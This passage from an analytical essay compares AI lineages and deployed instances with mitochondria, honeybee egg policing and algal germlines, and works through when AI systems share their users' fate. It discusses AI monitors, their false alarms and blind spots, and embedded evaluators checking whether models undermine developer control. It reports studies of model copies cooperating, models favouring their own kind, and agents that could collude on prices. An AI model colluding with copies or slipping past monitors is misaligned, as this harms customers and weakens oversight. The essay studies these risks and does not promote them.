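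Mitochondria pass almost entirely vertically, from parent to offspring, and in most animals they come only from the mother. Rainey notes that if both parents supplied them, different lines of mitochondria would conflict inside the same offspring, and nothing would stop harmful mutations from spreading. Inheritance from one parent keeps the mitochondria in each body closely related and ties them to one line of descent, so Rainey suggests that an AI system passed down in a family would work best if it came from a single parent.

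Mitochondria share only part of their host's fate. Men do not pass on their mitochondria, so a man's mitochondria do not spread when he has children. Suppose a mutation makes all of a woman's sons sterile but doesn't affect her daughters. This mutation would lose about half of its descendants if it were in an ordinary gene in the cell nucleus, but none if it were in the mitochondria.

The bacterium *Wolbachia* passes through the eggs of insects and related animals, so its hosts' sons do little to spread it. *The Hematopoietic Organ* describes how the bacterium alters its hosts' reproduction, either by increasing the proportion of females or by giving infected females an advantage over uninfected ones. A partner can therefore depend completely on its host's family line and still gain by harming some members of the family.

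### An AI system and one of its users

AI systems spread horizontally, because customers get them from a company rather than from their parents. The company can keep supplying a model to others whatever happens to any one customer. Transmission would be vertical only under an arrangement like Rainey's law, in which parents' AI systems are copied for their children.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Take an AI lineage to be a model together with the later models that inherit its behavior. Suppose that exploiting a user increases the lineage's future copies by a fraction *g*, but causes that user to fail. If all the lineage's future copies depended on that user, the failure would cost it a fraction *c* of them. If only a share *v* depends on that user, the cost is *vc*, so restraint pays when

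*vc* > *g*

With *c* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.05, *v* must exceed one sixth.

| The user | *v* | *vc* | Does restraint pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only family that can pass the AI on | 1 | 0.3 | yes |
| A client with a fifth of the business | 0.2 | 0.06 | yes |
| One of ten equal clients | 0.1 | 0.03 | no |
| One of 100 million equal users | 0.00000001 | 0.000000003 | no |

Exploitation can arise without anyone intending it, because developers may keep and copy the versions that bring in the most use or money. The shared-fate condition also protects large clients better than individuals. An AI lineage that got a fifth of its business from one government would share that government's fate much more than any individual citizen's.

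The last row exaggerates the danger in one way, because no single person among 100 million could increase a lineage's copies by 5%. If the gain comes from that person's own spending, it shrinks along with *v*. A system lowers its expected revenue if it gets a customer to spend 5% more but creates a 30% chance of losing that customer, however many other customers it has.

The individual is more exposed when the gain comes from elsewhere, such as from an advertiser who pays more than the person's subscription is worth. An AI can also harm people without losing them as users. A chatbot that made a lonely person lonelier might get more use from that person. This resembles the position of sons in the mitochondrial case, because the harm falls on a part of the person's life that doesn't affect whether the AI spreads.

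A saturated market might help align a company's interests with its customers', much as a shortage of uninfected hosts helps align a parasite's interests with its host's. A company that has run out of new customers depends more on its existing ones continuing to pay, but continued payment is only loosely connected to how well they are doing.

### Flaws that reach every user

Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so a harmful habit probably affects more than one person. The illustration then applies to everyone the habit harms, and *v* is their share of all users. A fixed gain of 5% is also more plausible here, because a change to a model could well increase its total use by that much.

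With the same numbers, the lineage would lose 30% of its future copies if a change ruined every user, and 7.5% if it ruined a quarter of them. Both changes would be bad for the lineage. But it would lose only 3% if a change ruined a tenth of its users, so exploitation could benefit the lineage even if it ruined ten million people in a user base of 100 million. The lineage shares a fate with its user base as a whole, which gives little protection to a minority of users.

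Users collectively have some power, since a developer whose model failed all of them at once could lose most of its customers and face lawsuits from many of them. But that power depends on the harm being noticed soon enough. A developer may replace a model several times before a slow harm, such as the loss of a skill, becomes obvious, and each new model may inherit the behavior that caused it.

Customers also need a better model to switch to, but different companies' models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Models from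 the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer can mislead any model or person. But the agreement isn't limited to multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known. The correlation between each pair of models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, which would have affected these figures.

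Shared fate is weaker when every rival has the same fault, because users have little reason to switch and the developer loses less when it harms them. If this reduced *c* from 0.3 to 0.1 in the illustration, exploitation would benefit the developer until it ruined more than half of all users, instead of a sixth.

People who are not customers have even less protection. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that used randomly chosen models to rank real résumés, with each firm interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Part of the gap is reasonable, since competent recruiters would also agree on some weak applicants. But when the models share a mistake, applicants cannot take their business elsewhere, because the firms are the customers.

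### Copies of one model as clones

All the copies of a model come from a single set of weights, which is as narrow a bottleneck as any in biology, and in that way they resemble the cells of one body. But a body's cells also live or die together, so what helps the body's eggs and sperm helps them all. Copies of a model work for different people, and the similarity that gives the copies something in common with one another doesn't give them anything in common with those people.

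How far copies of an AI model count as relatives depends on the behavior in question. Howe and colleagues note that for any trait, relatedness matters only at the genes that control it. Similarly, copies are identical in whatever the weights alone determine, but they can differ in anything that depends on their instructions or memories. For example, two copies that negotiate for rival firms have opposite goals even though their weights are the same.

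Relatedness also measures similarity beyond what chance would produce. Suppose half of all agents run model A and half run model B. If they meet at random, *r* is zero, even though each agent meets a copy of itself half the time. If agents meet copies of themselves 80% of the time, *r* is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If all agents ran the same model, selection would have no variation in weights to act on. Being clones is therefore not enough for selection to favor agents that help their copies.

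Copies could still cooperate by reasoning about their similarity. An agent that knows its opponent will probably make the same choice has reason to cooperate, because if it defects, its opponent probably will too. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* by supposing that if one player changes its choice, the other makes the same change with probability *b*.

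With the jail terms in Harré's prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection can expect 0 years with probability 1 − *b* and 2 years with probability *b*. That averages 2*b* years, compared with one year under mutual cooperation, so cooperation is the better choice if *b* exceeds one half. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold, with *b* in place of relatedness, because cooperating adds one year to a player's own term and takes two years off the other player's. But Harré's mechanism works through the players' expectations and needs no inheritance.

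Kundu and colleagues then told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent, from 0 to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and rarely the good of both players.

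The results rest on ten runs at each level, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. When models read one another's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it high and cooperated more reliably. Models from different companies might therefore treat each other as near copies when they are not.

Cooperation between agents can help or harm people, depending on what the agents are doing. Two delivery robots that give way to each other help everyone. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the suspects cooperate by staying silent, which hurts the prosecutor's case. Two pricing agents could likewise cooperate by keeping prices high, which would hurt customers. Similarity can also protect a host. Closely related mitochondria gain little by competing inside a cell, and several copies of an agent working for one person might likewise gain little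 by competing for that person's attention.

### Whether models favor their own kind

Cooperation between copies would be more worrying if AI models also favored one another over people. The evidence so far shows some preference for AI in general, but much less for a model's own copies.

Laurito and colleagues asked five models to choose between two products, two research papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models tended to choose the item with the AI-written description. For products described by GPT-4, they did so 77 to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed 21,828 of these choices to see whether models favored their own writing over that of other models. The estimated preference for their own writing was 1.9 percentage points, small enough to be chance. The data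 would almost certainly have revealed a preference of five points, but could have missed one of three. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer ones may differ.

Models also give slightly more weight to the opinions of other AI systems. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with a majority 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about its members, and 17.4% of the time when the experiment contrasted AI with humans and the majority was AI. They went along with a majority from their own model family 16.4% of the time, but that increase could have been chance. The effect is much larger in people, whose conformity rose from 32% to 58% in a classic experiment.

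Where models do favor their own family, they may be responding to names. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested groups of AI agents that could see a model family label for each member, and some of the labels were false. It found that the labels produced the group effect, not the actual families. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 linked their own names with positive words and competitors' names with negative ones. GPT-4o did not show this preference when accessed through its API, possibly because it didn't identify itself as GPT there.

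*CAREBench* (2026) provides some evidence of favoritism, though it did not focus on name labels. It found that models acting as judges were modestly more lenient toward answers from their own family. But a preference based on names would be a poor foundation for an alliance of copies, because any agent could claim the right name, and hiding the names would easily weaken the preference.

AI agents' general preference for AI writing is harder to remove and already has practical consequences. If AI agents do the shopping, a seller who writes a product description themselves may lose customers to one who uses a model, whichever company made the model. Sellers would then have a reason to depend on AI even if their human customers preferred human-written descriptions.

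## Whether AI agents can be policed as cells and insect workers are

When the members of a group don't share a fate, other members can still remove the gain from defection. The best-known example is the honeybee. A queen mates with 10 to 20 males, so most of her workers are half sisters, and the workers can lay eggs. Yet Ratnieks and Visscher estimated that only about one in a thousand of a colony's males are workers' sons. Workers keep the number down by eating one another's eggs.

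### Why honeybee workers police one another

Male bees develop from unfertilized eggs, so a worker can have sons without mating. Her relatedness to her own sons is 0.5, but to the queen's sons, her brothers, it is 0.25. She therefore gains if her sons replace some of the queen's. Whether the other workers lose depends on how many males the queen mated with.

A male has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to each daughter. Sisters with the same father share everything that came from him, which is half of their genes, and on average half of what came from their mother. This makes their relatedness 3/4. Sisters with different fathers share only the mother's part, so theirs is 1/4. If *k* males father equal numbers of workers, two workers have the same father with probability 1/*k*, and their average relatedness is 1/4 + 1/(2*k*). One more generation halves this figure, so a worker's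 average relatedness to other workers' sons is

1/8 + 1/(4*k*)

With two fathers this equals 1/4, the same as a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons. With more than two it is lower, and a worker gains by destroying another worker's egg if one of the queen's takes its place. (If some males father more workers than others, *k* is an effective number, smaller than the actual count.)

| Effective fathers | Relatedness between workers | Relatedness to other workers' sons | Relatedness to the queen's sons | Workers expected to lay without policing |
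|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 54% |

In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers derive the last column from Hamilton's rule, assuming that a worker who lays eggs does no other work. As more workers lay, each has a smaller chance of adding a son, and laying no longer has an advantage over working once a fraction (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) of them lay. If kinship were the only restraint, about half of all honeybee workers would therefore lay eggs.

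In 1989 Ratnieks and Visscher showed that honeybee workers discriminate strongly against worker-laid male eggs. In tests of this kind, researchers used forceps to move eggs into cells, mostly in unrelated colonies. Workers killed about 98% of the worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen's, which made policing look wasteful. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* measured the error rate again with queen-laid eggs that nobody had handled. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers removed only 9.6% of the queen's eggs from the cells for males and 4.1% from the cells for workers. Within three days the queen had replaced 85% of the missing eggs in the male cells and 61% in the worker cells.

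Policing also affects whether workers try to lay at all. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, report that workers lay about 7% of a honeybee colony's male eggs but produce only 0.1% of its adult males. In their model, laying stops paying once the survival of worker-laid eggs, relative to the queen's, falls below

(1 + 4*r*) × *q*/*n*

Here *n* is the number of workers, *r* is the relatedness between them, and *q* is the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one that a laying worker lays. For a honeybee colony with 35,000 workers, *r* = 0.3 and *q* = 25, the limit is 0.16%, so police would have to destroy more than 99.8% of worker-laid eggs before no worker gained by laying. In a colony of 350 workers with the same *r* and *q*, destroying 84% would be enough. A large colony loses very little when one worker is idle, so a worker can gain by laying even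 if her chance of having a son is tiny. Real honeybee policing falls slightly short of the limit, which fits the fact that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 workers still have active ovaries.

Two comparisons suggest that policing deters laying. In 2006 Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared nine wasp species and the honeybee, and found fewer laying workers in the species that killed worker-laid eggs more effectively. In honeybee colonies that have lost their queen, policing stops and about 40% of workers lay, compared with 0.1% in colonies with a queen. Ten species is a small sample, and a colony without a queen differs in other ways, since it is dying and raises one last batch of males. But the gap between the two honeybee figures is too large for kinship to explain, because both come from the same species.

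Biologists have disagreed about what workers gain by policing one another. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) examined 50 species and found that relatedness did not predict how many males the workers produced. In 43 species, workers were more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those they produced less than 10% of the males. Hammond and Keller concluded that workers also gain from policing because those that lay eggs neglect the brood, which makes the colony less productive. A later analysis of 90 species did find an effect of relatedness. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to one another's. Both explanations seem to be needed, since European hornets police even though their queens mostly mate once, which leaves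 workers more closely related to one another's sons. Humans and AI agents have no relatives in common, so only a gain in productivity could make policing worthwhile between them.

### Policing without kinship

Low relatedness can make policing more useful. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives each member of a group two traits, a tendency *z* to compete for more than its share and an investment *a* in policing. With a bar for the average in the group, and leaving out any cost of competing, a member's success is

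(1 − *ca*) × [*ā* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*] × [1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*]

The first factor subtracts the cost *c* of policing. The second is the member's share of the group's resources. Policing divides a fraction *ā* of these resources equally and leaves the rest open to competition. The third factor is the group's output, which falls as unchecked competition rises.

Without policing, competitiveness settles at 1 − *r* and each member's success at *r*. If everyone policed fully, each member's success would be 1 − *c*. Policing can start to spread when

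*r* < 1 − *c*

If full policing uses up a fraction *c* = 0.2 of a group's potential success, and relatedness *r* is 0.25, policing raises the group's success from 0.25 to 0.8. Near-clones already restrain themselves, so policing would use up their resources for little benefit.

Genes in one body police one another too. Paired chromosomes normally have equal chances of entering an egg or sperm cell, but some cheat and enter more than half, often while making the organism less fertile. Genes on the other chromosomes are hurt by the lower fertility without sharing the gain, so selection favors any that suppress the cheat. Frank credits the biologist Egbert Leigh with seeing that if no chromosome can enter more eggs or sperm than its partner, each does better only when the whole organism has more offspring.

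Policing fails if the parts don't respond to it. Plasmids are small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, and too many of them slow the host's growth. They produce an inhibitor that slows copying throughout the cell as they become crowded. *The Evolution of Collective Restraint* (Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues, 2013) reports a model in which stable restraint requires plasmids both to make the inhibitor and to respond to it, a trait the paper calls obedience. A plasmid that makes the inhibitor but barely responds to it copies faster than its neighbors. Obedience survives because these plasmids cannot move to other cells, and a cell full of disobedient ones grows slowly.

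Healthy cells in an animal's body stop dividing when they receive certain signals, many damaged cells kill themselves, and immune cells destroy some of those that don't. Cancer develops from cells that have lost these responses and that the immune system fails to remove. About half of human cancers have mutations in p53, a gene that normally stops damaged cells from dividing or makes them die. The controls have to work throughout an animal's life, because selection among the cells of one body can produce a tumor within years.

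Partners of different species can also police each other. Legumes such as soybeans feed bacteria that live in lumps on their roots, called nodules, and receive nitrogen in return. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe an experiment in which soybean plants cut the resources going to nodules whose bacteria supplied no nitrogen. The plant reacts to the missing nitrogen, whatever the cause, and this saves it resources. On coral reefs, small cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes bite off mucus or flesh instead. The larger fish avoid cleaners they have seen cheating, switch to others, or chase the cheater, which then behaves better.

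In all these cases, others can detect defection and gain by acting against it, and their action harms the defector or its lineage. Where some members specialize in policing, something must also stop the specialists from cheating.

### Whether people can detect defection by AI agents

Honeybees can usually tell whether an egg came from the queen or a worker. Defection by an AI agent is seldom so easy to identify. An agent that spends money without permission leaves a record, but one that steers customers toward its developer's other products may look helpful. People can most easily police what they can measure by results, as soybean plants do. A company could split similar work between agents from two suppliers, then give more to the supplier whose agents made fewer mistakes. This would catch poor work but not harm that falls on outsiders or appears years later.

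Policing also depends on early access. Honeybee workers decide which larvae become queens by controlling their food. *Melipona* bees, which produce far too many queens, raise queens and workers in identical closed cells. Their workers cannot intervene until the adults emerge, so they kill the surplus queens only after the colony has used resources to raise them. Outside evaluators of AI were in a similar position until recently, because developers often gave them a model only shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI testing organization Apollo Research, argues that this is too late to catch problems that arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally. Testing the finished model also doesn't show whether the company's own monitors cover every use of it.

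Those monitors are often AI models that check what other models do. They can check far more than people could, but even a good monitor raises many false alarms when defection is rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 98% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would, in a million actions, catch 98 of the 100 harmful actions and raise almost 10,000 false alarms.

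Honeybee workers that police the colony remove many of the queen's eggs by mistake. If workers lay 7% of the male eggs, and the police remove 98% of those and 9.6% of the queen's, more than half of the eggs they remove are the queen's. The colony can tolerate this because the queen lays more. Similarly, an AI monitor's false alarms are tolerable if the agent can repeat the harmless action after a quick check, but not if each one takes an hour of somebody's time.

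The choice of monitor also matters, because a copy of the agent's own model would probably share its blind spots. Copies of an AI model may need policing even though clones hardly do in Frank's model. Clones in nature restrain themselves because they share an interest in the group's success, which copies of an AI model need not share. A different developer's model would be a better monitor, though not a fully independent one.

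### Who gains from policing AI agents

People who detect defection may still leave others to deal with it. Economists study this problem with public-goods games. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and every token a player puts into a common pool pays each of the four 0.4 tokens. A player who contributes everything gives up 20 tokens and gets 8 back, so a free rider ends up 12 tokens better off than by contributing everything.

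Suppose players can now spend tokens to punish each other, and each token spent takes three from the target. One player spends 5 tokens and takes 15 from the free rider, more than the free rider saved. If the free rider then contributes fully in the next round, each of the other three gains 8 tokens. The two who didn't punish keep the full 8, while the punisher ends up only 3 ahead.

People often punish anyway. Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite an experiment in which the chance to punish made players cooperate more, and a comparison of 15 small-scale societies in which people cooperated more where they punished uncooperative members more. But not everyone has to take part. In a genetic model by Brandvain and Wade, police can coexist indefinitely with members that leave policing to others. Frank finds that the strongest or richest members do most of the policing, because it uses a smaller share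 of their resources.

For AI agents, the richest members are the developers and their largest customers. But a developer has little to gain from stopping behavior that brings in money at someone else's expense. The genome is better policed in this respect, because the genes that suppress a cheating chromosome are harmed by the cheating and gain nothing from it. The people closest to that position are the users or outsiders whom an agent harms, and they usually have the least access to evidence. A user who finds and reports a fault mainly helps the model's other users.

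Customers who switch suppliers avoid much of this problem. They benefit directly from a better partner, as a reef fish does when it leaves a cheating cleaner, and the developer loses revenue without anyone organizing a punishment. Han and colleagues also cite models in which artificial agents that favor partners with good reputations can start large-scale cooperation. But switching is harder for a company than for a reef fish, because the company may have to move its records and retrain its staff. Customers also punish only harm that they notice and care about.

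Governments can pay for policing that individuals would neglect. Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, compared the 26 cantons of Switzerland and found that those with less similar citizens spent more per person on police, as Frank's model suggests. Between 2005 and 2007, crime fell on average in the 16 cantons that raised spending and rose in the six that cut it. This evidence is weak because the changes in crime were small and the index of similarity combined only population size and the proportion of foreigners, so it may largely separate cities from the countryside. Still, it suggests that the theory can apply where the police are paid officials and the citizens are strangers.

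### What a penalty means to an AI instance

When honeybees eat a worker's egg, the worker is unharmed and can lay another. The deterrent works over many generations, because genes that incline workers to lay leave few copies and workers evolve to lay less.

An AI instance leaves no descendants, so shutting it down removes nothing from later generations. The developer would have to use the instance's record to retrain the model, replace it or withhold it from release for a penalty to work as it does in bees. Selection would then act on models. This requires the developer to treat the harm as a reason for change, so what the developer gains matters here too.

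Some animals respond to penalties within their own lifetime. In some ants, nestmates attack a worker that has started to lay, and her ovaries can shrink as a result. In the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, workers end a nestmate's attempt to overthrow the breeding female by pinning her down. These penalties achieve little if the target carries on as before, so they need something like the obedience of plasmids.

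An AI instance could respond in this way if it had information about the penalty before it acted and its training had made it avoid penalties. An announced fine would then work much like an instruction and be no more reliable than the training that makes a model follow instructions.

Memory also affects whether punishment works. In the public-goods example, the punisher recovers the 5 tokens only if the free rider contributes in the next round. An instance that ends with the conversation has no next round, and a new instance has no information about the fine unless someone supplies it. A long-running agent with saved memories and its own budget would be easier to deter, but it could also do more damage.

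Like a spending limit, removing the gain from defection works whether or not the defector responds. When honeybees eat a worker's egg, it never becomes a male, even if the worker lays again the next day. People can likewise cancel an AI agent's unauthorized payment, reject its faulty code or hold back its message before anyone receives it. This part of honeybee policing transfers best to AI instances because it doesn't depend on descendants, memory or a wish to avoid loss.

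Policing depends on speed and coverage. Honeybees have about three days to find a worker-laid egg before it hatches, whereas an AI agent's payment may go through in seconds. Honeybees can also miss some eggs, because one extra male does a colony almost no harm. If people stopped 99% of a million harmful actions by AI agents, 10,000 would still succeed. That might be acceptable for spam but not for actions that could each destroy a hospital's records.

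### Who polices the evaluators

In a honeybee colony, many workers can police the same egg, so no separate force controls enforcement. Human institutions rely more on specialists, who could neglect their work or abuse their power. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* (Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, 2023) models a society in which specialists police one another. Producers deal with each other in pairs and may cheat. Enforcers tax them and can punish them. The enforcers then meet in pairs, and each can attack the other to seize its revenue.

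Cooperation can last if enforcers punish every cheat and no honest producer, and attack only those enforcers who have broken these rules. The penalty must exceed what a producer saves by cheating, after tax. An enforcer must also lose more than twice as much in a fight as it loses by gathering information or by punishing a cheat, whichever loss is greater. But another outcome is always stable too, in which producers cheat and enforcers never punish them and always attack one another.

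Mohlin and colleagues simulated two cases that met these conditions. When a producer lost 1 unit by cooperating and its partner gained 4, honest enforcement became the most common strategy. When the producer lost 2 and the partner gained 3, and enforcers also lost more by enforcing, the enforcers who never punished did best. Honest policing can therefore be possible but unlikely to arise.

AI companies began to admit outside specialists in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The team has six members, who work on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four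 outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

The assessors at OpenAI have narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. Both arrangements let outsiders see more than testing a finished model would.

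The companies keep some control over what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from the removals it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

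Redactions went much further in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI.

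These rights are valuable because they let readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they don't let anyone else check the evaluator's judgment. In the model by Mohlin and colleagues, enforcers can keep one another honest only because they have information about one another's conduct. A company would come closer to meeting that condition if it gave two evaluators the same confidential evidence and let each comment publicly on the other's conclusions.

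Critics also question the evaluators' independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges cites METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's program because the company started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the program as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

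Gyges seems right about authority. A worker bee cannot dismiss the nestmates that eat her eggs, whereas a company can end an evaluator's access. Evaluators have some protection because ending their access after a critical report would damage the company's reputation. But they cannot impose penalties, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that their work may achieve little if it does not influence decisions about development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for an authority that can compel a bank to act. METR has no such authority behind it at Anthropic.

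## Reproductive division of labor and control over copying AI models

Honeybee workers have to police one another because they can still lay eggs. Fire ant colonies don't have this problem because their workers have no ovaries. A fire ant worker's genes can reach the next generation only through the queen's brood. If she kept food for herself, she might live a little longer, but the colony would raise fewer of her brothers and sisters.

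An animal's body divides reproductive labor in the same way, between the germline (the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm) and all its other cells. Policing removes the gain from defection after a member has defected, whereas sterility removes most of it beforehand. If AI systems were sterile in this sense, people would depend less on catching each act of defection.

### How body cells lose the ability to reproduce

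The green alga *Volvox carteri* has a very simple reproductive division of labor. *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity* (Grochau-Wright, Nedelcu and Michod, 2023) describes each alga as having 1,000 to 2,000 small body cells and up to 16 large germ cells. Each body cell has two flagella, whiplike threads that beat to keep the alga afloat, and never divides. The germ cells have no flagella, grow to as much as 1,000 times the volume of a body cell, and then divide to form new algae.

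A cell's size determines whether it becomes a body cell or a germ cell. In the smallest cells of the embryo, a gene called *regA* switches on and stops them from becoming germ cells. If a mutation disables *regA*, the body cells swim at first, but then they absorb their flagella, grow and reproduce. This harms the rest of the alga, because an alga that swims poorly sinks away from the light. In *Evolution of Individuality During the Transition from Unicellular to Multicellular Life* (Michod, 2007), the average swimming force per cell was 39% lower in a mutant strain than in normal algae, though the strains may also have differed in other genes.

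Small relatives of *Volvox*, such as the 8- to 16-celled *Gonium*, have no sterile cells. Michod argues that these algae cannot fully combine swimming with cell division. Their rigid cell walls let their flagella keep beating for only about five rounds of division, enough to produce 32 cells. A larger alga needs more rounds and would sink unless some of its cells kept swimming instead of dividing. The cells in a small colony are clones too, so high relatedness is not enough to produce sterile cells.

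Single-celled organisms need to stop reproducing under stress and start again when conditions improve, and the gene probably began as a way to control this. Grochau-Wright and colleagues think it later became permanently active in some cells of the ancestors of *Volvox*.

### Why specialists do better together

Michod (2006), in *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, calculates a group's fitness by multiplying the average survival of its cells by their average reproduction. An example with invented numbers compares two cells that each do both jobs with two that each do only one:

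| | Survival and reproduction of each cell | Fitness of each cell alone | Fitness of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two generalists | (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Two specialists | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The specialists do better as a group, although neither would leave any descendants alone. Michod writes the group's fitness as

*W* = *w̄* − Cov(*v*, *b*)

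where *w̄* is the average fitness the cells would have alone, *v* is survival and *b* is reproduction. For the specialists, *w̄* is zero and the covariance is −0.25, because the cell that is good at one task is bad at the other.

Specialization increases a group's fitness only if dividing effort between the two tasks is wasteful. If each generalist scored 0.5 on both, the two groups would be equally fit, and at 0.6 the generalists would be fitter, at 0.36. Michod simulated 10,000 cells in groups of six, using a trade-off that made divided effort wasteful. After 100 generations the cells had specialized completely, and their groups were about twice as fit as the best possible solitary cell. *Life History Tradeoffs, Division of Labor and Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Doulcier, Hammerschmidt and Bourrat, 2022) lists five assumptions behind the model, including that fitness is survival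 multiplied by reproduction and that each cell's contribution adds to the others'.

The same numbers can be used to work out when a body cell would gain by defecting. Suppose the first specialist starts to reproduce again and becomes a generalist with 0.4 for each task. Average survival falls to 0.2 and average reproduction rises to 0.7, so the group's fitness drops from 0.25 to 0.14. The defector's descendants account for 0.04 of the 0.14, whereas it had no descendants before.

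The defector's genes lose if the two cells are clones, because the total number of copies falls from 0.25 to 0.14, but they gain if the cells are unrelated. Relatives can therefore keep to a division of labor even when the workers could reproduce. Unrelated partners, such as people and AI systems, need something that prevents the nonreproducing partner from copying itself.

### Two life cycles in the laboratory

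Biologists are unsure how the first germlines arose, but they may have begun as cheats. *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In still broth, mutant cells that make a glue form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Further mutations produce cheats, which live in the mat without making glue and so weaken it until it collapses. But a cheat can start a new mat if some of its descendants begin making glue again.

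Hammerschmidt and colleagues grew mats for six days and then continued each line in one of two ways. In the cheat-embracing life cycle, they kept only the cheats and gave them three days to produce glue-making cells, one type of which founded the next mat. In the cheat-purging life cycle, they discarded the cheats and used glue-making cells throughout. Each treatment had 120 lines, in 15 populations of eight, and lasted ten generations. When a line failed, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a surviving line from the same population. In an earlier trial of the cheat-embracing cycle without replacement, all 120 lines died out by the sixth generation.

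| Change from the ancestors | Cheat-embracing cycle | Cheat-purging cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Success of lines at leaving new mats | rose | rose |
| Number of cells in a mat after six days | fell | rose |
| Production of cheats by the mat | earlier and more reliable | later and less reliable |

Lines that used cheats as their germline became better at producing each type of cell when the life cycle required it. In the most successful line, mutations had created a genetic switch that turned glue production on and off. The cheat-purging lines also left more new mats, but only because their individual cells competed better.

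Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the fitness of the group had become "decoupled" from that of its cells. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), which three of them co-wrote, corrects this interpretation. It points out that the experiment measured the success of mats over a whole life cycle but that of cells over only part of one. If mats stay about the same size, the two cannot diverge over many cycles, because twice as many mats contain twice as many cells. The cells grew more slowly within a mat, and in exchange their lineages lasted longer.

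### Training as a germline

Like a fire ant worker, an AI instance normally doesn't reproduce. Anything it works out is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it, and the next instance starts from the same weights. As Boudry and Friederich argued, the developer's decisions about which models to train and release work as a germline. The deployed instances work as the body.

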